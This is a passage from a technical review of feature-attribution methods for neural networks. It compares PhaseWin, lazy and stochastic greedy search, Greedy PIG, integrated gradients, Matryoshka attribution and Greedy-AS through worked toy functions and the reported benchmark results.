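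PhaseWin has computed nine gains to choose three regions, where plain greedy search would have computed 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. The two-sided score takes two model evaluations per gain, so PhaseWin has used 18 evaluations instead of 30. The next scan covers regions 4 and 5. The pseudocode in the longer paper doesn't show region 4 returning to the pool, and it drops region 6 permanently. A complete ordering must include both regions, so we assume that region 4 returns to the pool and region 6 goes at the end of the ordering.

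### The assumptions behind the linear cost

Gu and colleagues claim that the number of model evaluations PhaseWin needs grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Their proof uses the blocks of regions described in the previous section. It assumes that the first region from a new block raises the score more than any further region from a block already covered, that adding a region never lowers the score, and that a new block's contribution never grows as the search covers other blocks.

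Under these assumptions, the best region in each scan comes from a new block as long as one is available. With q blocks, the search therefore takes at most q + 1 phases, the last of which handles any leftover regions. Each phase computes at most n gains in its scan and, if the window size is fixed, re-scores a number of gains proportional to n. The total is therefore proportional to (q + 1)n, which is linear in n if dividing the image more finely does not create more blocks.

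This proof doesn't establish that the number of model evaluations grows linearly for the two-sided score that PhaseWin uses in the experiments. As the previous section showed, that score allows only blocks of a single region, so q equals n and the bound is quadratic again.

The evidence for linear growth is therefore experimental. Gu and colleagues explained correct detections by Grounding DINO on photographs from the COCO collection, keeping the window size and exit threshold fixed. PhaseWin used on average 537 evaluations for 50 regions, 707 for 64 and 1,193 for 100, while greedy search used 2,549, 4,133 and 10,100. Doubling the number of regions from 50 to 100 therefore multiplied PhaseWin's evaluations by 2.2, which is close to linear. But in the main experiments, which use a larger window and a different exit threshold for 100 regions, PhaseWin needed 2,853 evaluations, 5.3 times as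 many as for 50. Gu and colleagues report no insertion scores for the test with fixed settings, so it doesn't show how much the smaller window reduces accuracy.

### Pruning and synergistic pairs

Old gains can be misleading when regions work together. Suppose region 1 is worth 3 alone, region 2 is worth nothing alone, and the two together are worth 8. A search on the value function v starts with region 1. Plain greedy search then re-scores region 2, finds that its gain has risen from 0 to 5, and can take it next. PhaseWin, as the longer paper describes it, sorts the regions by the gains it computed before accepting region 1, so it discards region 2 even though its gain is now 5.

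The conference version rescans the regions after accepting the first region of a phase, so it would detect the rise to 5. This adds a scan to every phase and doesn't help a region whose partner enters later, through the window.

The two-sided score gives some protection because it sums a region's gain when it comes first and its gain when it comes last. Region 2 scores 0 + 5 = 5 and region 1 scores 3 + 8 = 11, so PhaseWin defers region 2 instead of discarding it.

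The protection fails if a third region duplicates what the pair provides. Let v be 3 if region 3 is present or if regions 1 and 2 are both present, and 0 otherwise. Region 1 adds nothing when it comes first, because region 2 is missing, or when it comes last, because region 3 already produces the full output. The same is true of region 2, so both score 0, while region 3 scores 3. Once region 3 is in the subset, adding region 1 would raise the two-sided score by another 3, because removing regions 1 and 3 together eliminates the output. But by then PhaseWin, in the longer paper's version, has discarded regions 1 and 2. The insertion curve is unaffected, since region 3 alone produces the full output, but the deletion curve may fall later than it could.

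Gu and colleagues say PhaseWin rarely discards anything because their discard ratio is so small, but they give no counts. Whenever the best gain is positive, the discard limit is too, so a region with zero or negative gain is discarded however small the ratio. Delay is probably the more common problem. A deferred region isn't rescored until the next scan, even if its partner has already joined the subset.

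### The ImageNet test

Gu and colleagues tested PhaseWin on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly. They divided each photograph into a nominal 50 superpixels and compared PhaseWin with plain greedy search, RISE, and HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output.

| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Model evaluations |
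|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1625 | 872 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.2617 | 1,536 |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 5,000 |

PhaseWin keeps 97 per cent of greedy search's insertion AUC with half the evaluations, and it beats both random-masking methods while using fewer evaluations than either. The savings were similar on two other classifiers. PhaseWin keeps less of greedy search's insertion AUC on misclassified images. The average over the three classifiers is 93 per cent when the target is the wrong class that the model predicted, and 87 per cent when the target is the true class.

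Greedy search used 1,736 evaluations, fewer than the 2,550 that the formula n(n + 1) gives for 50 regions. Gu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the images probably had fewer than 50 regions. SLIC, the program that made the superpixels, treats the requested number as a target and often returns fewer. The formula gives 1,722 for 41 regions.

The captioning experiments support this explanation. Greedy search used about 4,169 evaluations with SLICO, a variant of SLIC, almost exactly the formula's value for the 64 regions requested. In the other captioning test it used 2,932, which corresponds to about 54 regions, and Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the segmentation method. If this explanation is right, greedy search did not stop early on ImageNet, and the comparison with PhaseWin is fair but applies to about 41 regions.

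### Speed-ups by task

Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin uses about 1.9 times fewer evaluations than greedy search for classification and 3.2 to 29 times fewer for Grounding DINO. The 29-fold reduction comes from comparing greedy search on 100 regions with PhaseWin on 50, for rare objects the detector had missed. In that comparison, PhaseWin's insertion AUC is about a third lower (0.079 versus 0.116). When both methods use the same number of regions, the speed-ups for Grounding DINO range from 3.0 to 6.7.

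The next table compares the two methods at equal numbers of regions. LVIS is a photo dataset with many rare kinds of objects, and Qwen2.5-VL is a model that writes captions.

| Task and model | Regions requested | Greedy evaluations | PhaseWin evaluations | Speed-up | Share of greedy insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 | 1,736 | 872 | 2.0 | 97% |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64 | 4,169 | 1,413 | 3.0 | 99% |
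| COCO detection, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,549 | 537 | 4.7 | 92% |
| COCO detection, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 2,853 | 3.5 | 94% |
| LVIS missed objects, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 1,509 | 6.7 | 82% |
| COCO detection, Florence-2 | 50 | 2,548 | 2,184 | 1.2 | 99% |

In these results, PhaseWin loses the most faithfulness where it saves the most model evaluations. According to the conference paper's abstract, PhaseWin keeps over 95 per cent of greedy search's faithfulness with 20 per cent of the evaluations. When faithfulness is measured by insertion AUC, none of the paper's six comparisons on correct Grounding DINO results reaches both figures.

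PhaseWin saves few model evaluations on Florence-2, the model whose response curve suggested strong synergy. Gu and colleagues explain that the method exploits local submodularity, which Florence-2 mostly lacks. When gains rise as the subset grows, the gains from a scan are soon out of date, and PhaseWin has to compute nearly as many gains as greedy search does.

### Images where PhaseWin falls far behind

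On classification, the gap between the two searches varies widely from image to image. Gu and colleagues compared them on 27,000 cases, counting each misclassified image once for the wrong class and once for the true class. Greedy search's insertion AUC was 4.1 points higher on average (on a scale of 0 to 100). It was more than ten points higher in 13.1 per cent of the cases, and these cases account for over half of greedy search's total advantage. The proportion of such cases ranges from 7.7 to 20.1 per cent, depending on the classifier.

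Gu and colleagues describe these as cases with unstable early rankings, in which a region's first score poorly predicts its later contribution. They defined the 13.1 per cent by the size of greedy search's lead and did not measure ranking instability across the group. They base their explanation on the three images with the largest gaps. In those images, small superpixels had split up noisy or background evidence, and using fewer regions removed most of the gap.

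Synergy could produce the same symptoms. If several fragments matter only together, each scores low at first and higher once the others are present. A coarser division may put them all into one region, so the search no longer has to find the combination. Gu and colleagues blame the segmentation rather than PhaseWin for these cases, but plain greedy search handled the same segmentation.

They also report that excluding these cases leaves a gap of at most 2 per cent. This is weak reassurance, because removing the images on which one method does much better will always shrink its average lead.

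### Lazy and stochastic greedy search

Two older methods also let greedy search use fewer model evaluations. Lazy greedy search, which Michel Minoux proposed in 1978, stores the most recent gain of each region and re-scores the region with the highest one. If the new gain is still at least as high as every other stored gain, the search accepts the region. Otherwise it stores the new gain and tries the next region.

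For a submodular function, lazy greedy search makes the same choices as plain greedy search, apart from ties. Gains can only fall as the subset grows, so a stored gain is an upper limit on the current one. If a region's re-scored gain is at least as high as the next stored gain, no region further down the list can be better. In the six-region example, lazy greedy search would accept region 2 at 75, because the next stored gain is 70. Before accepting region 3 at 60, it would re-score region 4, whose stored gain is 65, a check that PhaseWin skips.

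Without submodularity, adding one region to the subset can raise another region's gain. Lazy greedy search may then overlook the second region because its stored gain is too low. As the previous section showed, the two-sided score is submodular only when no search is needed. The savings are also modest, at about 30 per cent of the gains that plain greedy search computes, according to Gu and colleagues.

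Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues proposed stochastic greedy search in 2015. At each step, it scores only a random sample of the remaining regions and adds the best one. To choose k of n regions, it samples about (n/k) · ln(1/ε) regions per step, where ε is the acceptable loss. With ε = 0.1, choosing 10 of 50 regions takes about 12 scores per step, or about 120 in total, compared with 455 for plain greedy search. If the function is monotone and submodular, the chosen subset achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible value.

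That guarantee covers only the final subset, whereas insertion AUC depends on the whole ordering. With all 50 regions to order, the formula gives a sample size of only about three per step, so the first region would be the best of three random ones. A larger sample would give a better ordering but require more model evaluations.

Of the three methods, only lazy greedy search exactly reproduces plain greedy search whenever the function is submodular. Stochastic greedy search may miss the best region at any step. PhaseWin may accept a region without checking the other candidates, so its worst-case guarantee is weaker. Gu and colleagues calculate that, for a monotone submodular score and the settings in their experiments, PhaseWin reaches at least 31.5 to 36 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 63 per cent for plain greedy search.

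## Greedy PIG: choosing features by repeatedly recomputed gradients

PhaseWin and lazy greedy search save computation by re-scoring fewer features, but every score still takes at least one run of the model. If the model is differentiable, as neural networks are, a single gradient computation can score all the features at once. The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

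*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, Google Research, 2023) uses gradients to run a greedy search over inputs with more than 100,000 features. PIG stands for "path integrated gradients", the paper's name for an older attribution method usually called integrated gradients.

### Integrated gradients

The slope at the input itself can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance:

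IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope, 1/2, times the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

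We can relate this to subsets by giving each feature a weight w between 0 (masked) and 1 (kept), where values in between blend the baseline with the input. The output is then a function g of the weights. When every weight is 0 or 1, g differs from the value function v only by a constant. A feature's integrated-gradients score is the average slope of g with respect to that feature's weight as all the weights rise together from 0 to 1.

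### How one pass divides or misplaces credit

Function B, in which features 1 and 2 are duplicates and feature 3 is independent, has a simple differentiable version:

g = 3(w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂) + w₃.

The slope in w₁ is 3(1 − w₂). It falls from 3 to 0 along the line because w₂ also rises, and feature 2 supplies the same evidence as feature 1. Feature 1's score is the average slope, 1.5. Feature 2 also scores 1.5 and feature 3 scores 1, so choosing the two highest scores again gives the redundant pair {1, 2}.

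These are the Shapley values from the first section. The two methods agree whenever g is linear in each weight separately, because the slope at point t is then the feature's average marginal gain when every other feature is present with probability t. Neural networks rarely have this form. Consider min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number along the entire line. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

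Correlated features can also get misleading scores. For a linear regression scored by its squared error, a lemma by Axiotis and colleagues implies that a feature's score is its coefficient times its covariance with the target. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the voice perfectly, but the second recording scores zero because it is uncorrelated with the voice. If it also picks up a little of the voice, its score becomes negative.

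Axiotis and colleagues show that a feature's score differs from its marginal gain when added alone by at most half the largest total of the mixed second derivatives between that feature and the others. These derivatives measure how much one feature's slope depends on another's weight. Function B reaches this limit, since feature 1 gains 3 alone and scores 1.5, and the mixed derivative is −3.

### The algorithm

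Greedy PIG recomputes the scores after each selection:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Compute integrated gradients for the features outside S, along the line on which the weights of the selected features stay at 1 and all the others rise from 0 to 1.
3. Add the z features with the highest scores to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

In function B with z = 1, the first round picks feature 1 (or 2, since they tie). In the second round, w₁ is fixed at 1, so the slope in w₂ is 3(1 − 1) = 0 everywhere on the new line. Feature 3 still scores 1, so the search picks it and ends with the best pair, {1, 3}. In the microphone example, fixing the first recording leaves only the noise as error, so the second recording's score rises from 0 to the variance of the noise it removes.

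A product of two features tests the opposite case. The differentiable version of function A is g = 3w₁w₂ + w₃. At the baseline, the slope in w₁ is 3w₂ = 0, so the gradient there doesn't show that features 1 and 2 matter. Further along the line, w₂ and the slope are both positive, and the slope averages 1.5 over the whole line. Greedy PIG picks feature 1. The slope in w₂ is then 3 along the whole new line, so Greedy PIG picks feature 2 next.

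Axiotis and colleagues also tried Sequential Gradient, a variant that needs less computation because it replaces the average in step 2 with the single gradient at the start of the line. In the small functions, that gradient equals the marginal gains, so the variant makes the same choices as plain greedy search on v.

| Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | A (product) | B (duplicates) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy PIG, round 1 (same as integrated gradients) | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 |
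| Greedy PIG, round 2 | fixed, 3, 1 | fixed, 0, 1 |
| Greedy PIG's pair and its value | {1, 2}: 3 | {1, 3}: 4 |
| Sequential Gradient, round 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Sequential Gradient, round 2 | 0, 0, fixed | fixed, 0, 1 |
| Sequential Gradient's pair and its value | {1, 3}: 1 | {1, 3}: 4 |

Greedy PIG finds the best pair in both functions, although its first-round scores are the same for both. It can tell the functions apart because the second round recomputes the other features' scores after the first feature is chosen.

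### Where the averaged slope fails

Greedy PIG's success on function A depends on how much each term is worth. If feature 3 were worth 2 instead of 1, it would have the highest score in the first round. Greedy PIG would then end with a pair worth 2, although {1, 2} is worth 3. It could not drop feature 3 after selecting it. The problem grows with the size of the group, since each feature in a product of m features worth c in total gets a first-round score of only c/m.

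Duplicate features dilute the scores in the same way. Suppose four features carry the same evidence, worth 3 if at least one of them is present, and many independent features are worth 1 each. Each duplicate scores 3/4 as long as none of them is in the subset, so Greedy PIG picks every independent feature first. With a budget of five features, its subset is worth 5. Plain greedy search and Sequential Gradient both pick one duplicate first and then four independent features, for a total of 7. Images may well contain such groups, since neighbouring pixels often show the same thing.

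Selecting several features per round also brings back some of the redundancy that recomputation is meant to remove. With z = 2, Greedy PIG picks both duplicates in function B in the first round.

Its scores are not complete either. In function B, features 1, 3 and 2 score 1.5, 1 and 0 when the search picks them, for a total of 2.5 instead of 4. Axiotis and colleagues say they aim to attribute a prediction to a few features, so the method doesn't suit users who want all redundant features to receive equal credit.

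### ImageNet images

Axiotis and colleagues explained the predictions of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, for 1,466 random ImageNet photographs. They treated each pixel's three colour values as separate features, giving 150,528 features per image, and used uniform grey as the baseline. Integrated gradients averaged 2,000 gradients, and Greedy PIG also used 2,000, split into 100 rounds of 20.

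One score is the insertion AUC for the predicted class's probability, starting from the grey image. The other replaces that probability with the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for all classes are from those for the complete image. Both scores use the median over the images at each number of features.

| Method | Probability AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence AUC (lower is better) |
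|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 2.081 |
| Guided version (adapts the path) | 0.262 | 2.064 |
| Smoothed version (averages over noisy copies) | 0.443 | 1.137 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.666 |

On ResNet50, a larger classifier, Greedy PIG had a probability AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.394 for integrated gradients. In one photograph of a tabby cat, the 15,000 features that Greedy PIG ranked highest, a tenth of the total, alone gave a probability of 0.997, while the top 15,000 from integrated gradients gave 0.00003.

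Axiotis and colleagues sorted features by the absolute value of their scores, which may explain part of the gap. Integrated gradients nearly always gives some features negative scores, and these can be larger in size than the positive ones, so this sorting can put features that lower the output near the front. Greedy PIG produced no negative scores in practice. Greedy PIG's search also maximizes the quantity the first measure tests, and with so many separate colour values to choose from, it may find speckled patterns that raise the model's output without showing the object.

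In a second experiment that addresses this concern, Axiotis and colleagues joined four photographs that the model had classified confidently into a grid, then used each method to explain each class in turn. An explanation passed if most of its top 15,000 features lay in the quarter showing that class. Over 25 grids, Greedy PIG passed 83 per cent of the time and integrated gradients 66 per cent. Greedy PIG's chosen features are therefore usually in the right place, although its advantage over integrated gradients is much smaller here than in AUC.

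### Citation links and advertising data

Greedy PIG can also select features other than parts of an image, such as links in a graph. The ogbn-arxiv task is to predict a research paper's subject from its text and its citation links to other papers. Axiotis and colleagues used a trained graph neural network, which passes information along these links. They treated each link as a feature and used the graph without links as the baseline. Greedy PIG could remove more than half of the links with a negligible effect on accuracy, and it preserved accuracy better than integrated gradients or random selection.

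They also used it to find the links behind the prediction for a single paper. The chosen links led to more closely related papers than random links did, but this evidence is weak because it rests on a few examples and their own judgement of which papers were related.

The Criteo experiment selects features for a whole dataset. The data record whether people clicked on advertisements, with 39 columns describing each case. Axiotis and colleagues trained a network on all the columns, ranked the columns by their effect on the network's average loss, and trained new networks on only the top k. Every method used the same 150,000 batches of 512 examples to compute its ranking. The table gives the new networks' loss on validation data (lower is better).

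| Method | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.4827 | 0.4641 | 0.4605 | 0.4533 |
| Sequential Gradient | 0.4728 | 0.4629 | 0.4551 | 0.4508 |
| Greedy PIG, 5 gradients per round | 0.4723 | 0.4627 | 0.4531 | 0.4509 |

Recomputation helps at every size, but by at most about 2 per cent. The lead at ten columns is only 0.0014, and it is hard to know whether that is more than noise without figures for repeated runs. Averaging gradients along the line improves little on using a single gradient here, except at 20 columns.

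### Cost compared with re-scoring every candidate

Greedy PIG computes one gradient per point on the line in each round, so the total number of gradients is the number of rounds times the number of points and doesn't depend directly on the number of features. For the ImageNet images, the total is 2,000 gradients. Plain greedy search would need about 11 billion model evaluations to order 150,528 features one at a time. Even if it added features in 100 equal batches, re-scoring all the remaining features before each batch would take about 7.6 million evaluations.

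The advantage disappears when there are few features. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. To order 50 image regions one at a time, with 20 gradients per round, Greedy PIG needs 1,000 gradients, equivalent to about 3,000 forward passes, while plain greedy search on v needs 1,275. Sequential Gradient would need only 50 gradients.

### Dependence on gradients, baseline and path

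Greedy PIG needs the model's gradients, so it cannot be used on models whose interface gives users only outputs. It also cannot be used on decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

Greedy PIG depends on the baseline, as any masking method does, and on how the model behaves on inputs partway between the baseline and the original. A search over subsets never uses those intermediate inputs, so two models can give the same output on every subset and still get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to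 characterize integrated gradients uniquely. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) change both the path and the baseline to reduce noise and avoid an arbitrary choice of baseline. None of these papers shows which path leads to the best subset, and Axiotis and colleagues leave open what assumptions about a real model would give their search a guarantee.

### Matryoshka attribution: training an ordering

The more recent *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordering by gradient descent instead of building it one selection at a time, so it can revise early choices. The paper applies this mainly to the internal components of language models, such as neurons, but the principle is the same for input features. A kept component works normally, and a masked one takes the value it has when the model reads a contrasting text.

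Each component has a trainable score, initially zero. Every training step draws a random budget k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the model with each component partly masked according to its weight, and adjusts the scores so that the model better retains its original answer. A larger budget raises every weight, so the subsets for different budgets are nested. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the first step gives on average a version of integrated gradients that counts the middle of the integration path more heavily. Later steps compute gradients at masks that reflect the current scores, and any score can still rise or fall.

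Arora and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Training took 500 backward passes per task for large components and 5,000 for the connections between them, while integrated gradients with ten points took 1,000 to 10,000. These figures cover a whole task, whereas Greedy PIG uses 2,000 gradients to explain one image.

The benchmark's main score is the area under a curve, where a curve value of 1 means the kept components fully reproduce the model's preference for the right answer. Matryoshka attribution averaged 2.06 for large components, 0.77 more than integrated gradients, and scored higher in all 12 combinations. For connections, it led by 4.83.

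A score above 1 means that some subsets exaggerate the model's preference, which is questionable to reward. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which records how often the right answer still wins and gives more weight to small subsets. For single neurons, integrated gradients averages 0.60 on compactness over eight tasks, compared with 0.56 for Matryoshka attribution. Drawing small budgets more often during training raises Matryoshka attribution slightly above integrated gradients on compactness, but lowers its average on the main score from 6.2 to 3.9.

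Arora and colleagues did not include Greedy PIG in their comparison. Their method also returns a single ordering, so in function A it can't give both the best single feature and the best pair.

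## Greedy-AS: a regression over random subsets at every greedy step

Greedy PIG finds the best pair in function A because it scores features 1 and 2 while both are partly present. Greedy-AS (short for "aggregation score") achieves something similar without blending the input with a baseline. It scores each feature by its average contribution to random subsets of the others, adds the features with the best scores, then draws new subsets and rescores the remaining features. The method comes from *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020; ICLR 2021).

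### The smallest change that alters the prediction

With a black baseline, masking a black pixel changes nothing, even if the model would give a different answer were the pixel white. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measure how far an attacker would have to shift the input to change the predicted class. For a subset S of the features, they define

D(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S.

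Here f gives the predicted class, δ is the change to the input, and ‖δ‖ is its length, which in the experiments is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In their conference slides, Hsieh and colleagues describe two ways to judge a subset S with this distance:

- Necessity: only the features in S may change. If they matter, a small change is enough, so a low D(S) is good.
- Sufficiency: the features in S stay fixed and all the others may change. If S contains what matters, the attacker needs a large change, so a high D(N without S) is good.

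To see how these criteria behave, suppose a linear model adds up three features with weights 2, 2 and 1, and its prediction changes once the sum falls by 6. The shortest way to do this is to change each feature in proportion to its weight, so D(S) is 6 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. With all three features free to change, the distance is 6/3 = 2. Fixing feature 1 raises it to about 2.7, and fixing features 1 and 2 raises it to 6. Fixing feature 1 adds about 0.7 when the other features are free, but about 3.3 when feature 2 is already fixed. The features have synergy under the sufficiency criterion even though the model only sums them, because an attacker who can't change one feature will change another.

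If no feature is allowed to change, the attacker can't succeed and the distance is infinite. A program therefore needs an upper limit on the distances it searches.

Computing D(S) exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. PGD repeatedly moves the permitted features in the direction that most weakens the prediction, and pulls the input back whenever it moves beyond a set distance. They then use binary search to look for the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds. This distance is an upper bound on D(S), since a better attack might succeed at a shorter one.

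### The algorithm

Plain greedy search has trouble with both criteria at the first step. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels. For necessity, the first step lets the attack change only one pixel at a time, which will rarely turn one digit into another at any reasonable distance, so nearly all the pixels look equally useless. For sufficiency, the first step fixes one pixel and lets the attack change the other 783. In a linear model with equal weights, fixing one pixel raises the distance by only 0.06 per cent, which is probably less than the attack's own error.

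Greedy-AS tests large groups of features instead. Let h(S) be the criterion, which is D(N without S) for sufficiency and D(S) for necessity.

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Draw random subsets A of the features outside S, including each feature with probability 1/2.
3. Compute h(S ∪ A) for each subset A.
4. Fit the formula h(S ∪ A) ≈ c + Σ wᵢbᵢ by least squares, where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is in A and 0 otherwise.
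5. Add to S the features with the highest coefficients wᵢ for sufficiency, or the lowest for necessity.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until S has the required size.

Hsieh and colleagues draw 5,000 subsets for each regression and add 5 per cent of all the features at each step. They mention that Edith Elkind and colleagues had a similar idea at about the same time, in work on choosing committees by vote.

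### Why the coefficients are Banzhaf values

Suppose the regression uses every subset once. Feature i is then present in half of them, and its presence says nothing about which other features are present. The indicators bᵢ are therefore uncorrelated, so each gets the same coefficient as it would in a regression on that indicator alone. For an indicator that is either 0 or 1, this is a difference between two averages:

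wᵢ = (average of h over subsets with i) − (average of h over subsets without i).

Each subset that contains feature i has a partner that is the same except that it lacks i. Pairing them shows that the difference equals the average marginal gain from adding i, taken over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. This average is the Banzhaf value. Hsieh and colleagues credit the result to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman, who published it in 1992. Patel and colleagues use its extension to regressions with interaction terms.

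The argument works for any set function, including the small functions such as A. In A, the four subsets with feature 1 have values 0, 3, 1 and 4, which average 2. The four without it have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The coefficient of feature 1 is the difference, 1.5, which is its Banzhaf value from the first section. This coefficient is correct even though the regression fits badly. The fitted formula, −0.75 + 1.5b₁ + 1.5b₂ + b₃, misses each of the eight values by 0.75.

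At later steps, every sample includes the features already in S, so the coefficients are Banzhaf values for the remaining features, averaged over only the subsets that contain S. The second regression can therefore distinguish functions that the first cannot.

| Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regression | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Second regression | fixed, 3, 1 | fixed, 0, 1 | 0, 0, fixed |
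| Pair and its value | {1, 2}: 3 | {1, 3}: 4 | {1, 3} or {2, 3}: 4 |

In A and B, features 1 and 2 tie in the first regression, and the table shows the case where the search takes feature 1. With feature 1 fixed, feature 2 always adds 3 in A and nothing in B, so the search finds the best pair in both, including A, where plain greedy search missed it.

The scores for A and B are the same as Greedy PIG's. In the differentiable versions of these functions, the Banzhaf value is the slope at the point where every feature has a weight of 1/2, while Greedy PIG averages the slope over the line from 0 to 1. When only pairs of features interact, the slope changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average equals its value at the midpoint. The two methods can differ when three or more features interact.

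### Greedy selection and regression compared

To separate the effects of regression and repetition in Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues compared it with plain greedy search and with a single regression whose coefficients determine the entire feature order. They evaluated each ordering using its top 5, 10, and so on up to 45 per cent of the features, and took the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 100 images. The table also includes three established methods, including SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, and BBMP (black-box meaningful perturbation), which uses gradient descent to find a small mask that changes the output.

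| Method | MNIST sufficiency (higher is better) | MNIST necessity (lower is better) | ImageNet sufficiency (higher is better) | ImageNet necessity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Single regression | 86.37 | 83.59 | 24.54 | 47.07 |
| Plain greedy search | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |
| Leaving one out | 76.59 | 98.82 | 23.54 | 52.77 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
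| BBMP | 81.31 | 173.90 | 22.60 | 154.14 |

The single regression beats plain greedy search in all four columns. For necessity on MNIST, it comes within 1 per cent of Greedy-AS, which needs nine regressions to select 45 per cent of the pixels. The single regression achieves 99 per cent of the improvement from plain greedy search to Greedy-AS for necessity on MNIST, and 79 per cent on ImageNet. For sufficiency, it achieves only 19 per cent on MNIST and 32 per cent on ImageNet, so most of that improvement comes from repeating the regression.

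Hsieh and colleagues argue that repeating the regression helps because a single regression gives equal weight to interactions among all features, when only those with the most important features matter. Later regressions concentrate on these interactions because the selected features are always present. The sufficiency results fit this explanation well, but repetition had little room to improve necessity on MNIST.

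Plain greedy search does worse than leaving one out in three of the four columns, even though, unlike leaving one out, it directly optimizes the criterion. Hsieh and colleagues say this is because it ignores interactions, which lets noise into the selection. The first-step problem described above is a likely cause. They also found that plain greedy search behaves much like Greedy-AS on sentences, where there are few words to choose from and fixing or changing one has a larger effect.

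### Comparison with other attribution methods

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether Greedy-AS differed significantly from six other methods. These were the three in the table plus the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and CFX, which looks for a similar input that the model classifies differently. On MNIST, Greedy-AS was significantly better than all six on both criteria. On ImageNet, it was significantly better than all six on sufficiency and four on necessity, where its differences from the plain gradient and CFX were not significant.

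Local linearity may explain the plain gradient's good result. In a linear model, the features with the largest gradients are exactly the ones that minimize D(S), and many models are nearly linear over short distances. Greedy-AS has an advantage in these tests because it optimizes the criteria used to compare the methods. It also did well on insertion, but its deletion results were more mixed.

On MNIST, Greedy-AS often selects black pixels as well as white ones. For an image of a 1, it selects background to the left of the stroke, where added white pixels could turn the digit into a 4 or a 7. Greedy-AS can also explain why the model chose one class over another if an attack counts as successful only when it produces that other class. Hsieh and colleagues used this version to explain why a 7 was not a 9, and it highlighted the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop of a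 9. To explain why the 7 was not a 2, it highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2.

They also tested a model that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Greedy-AS scored 2.13 on sufficiency, compared with 1.97 for the plain gradient, the best of the other methods. On necessity it scored 2.41, compared with 2.91. In a user study, 30 people with a background in computer science marked the words they considered most relevant to the topic of each sentence. The five words that Greedy-AS ranked highest matched theirs 68 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the next-best method. For the single top word, two other methods matched more often. The study measures agreement with what people expect the model to use, which may differ from what it actually uses.

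### How much computation it takes

One evaluation of D(S) takes far more computation than one run of the model. Each PGD attack takes 100 gradient steps, and the binary search repeats the attack at several distances. If the binary search takes ten rounds, one evaluation requires 1,000 gradients and one regression requires 5 million. Selecting the top 20 per cent of the features takes four regressions, or 20 million gradients. By comparison, Greedy PIG used 2,000 gradients to explain an ImageNet photograph.

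Hsieh and colleagues report that selecting the top 20 per cent took 13.6 seconds per image on MNIST and 136 seconds on ImageNet, using a GTX 1080 Ti. These times are hard to reconcile with the settings. On MNIST, four steps of plain greedy search require about 2,900 evaluations and four steps of Greedy-AS require 20,000, yet Greedy-AS took only 1.4 times as long. On ImageNet, the plain gradient took 0.024 seconds. Even without the binary search, Greedy-AS would need 2 million gradients, which would take over 13 hours at that rate. Processing many inputs at once would shorten this, but probably not by the factor of 350 needed to reach 136 seconds. The timed runs may have used fewer subsets or shorter attacks.

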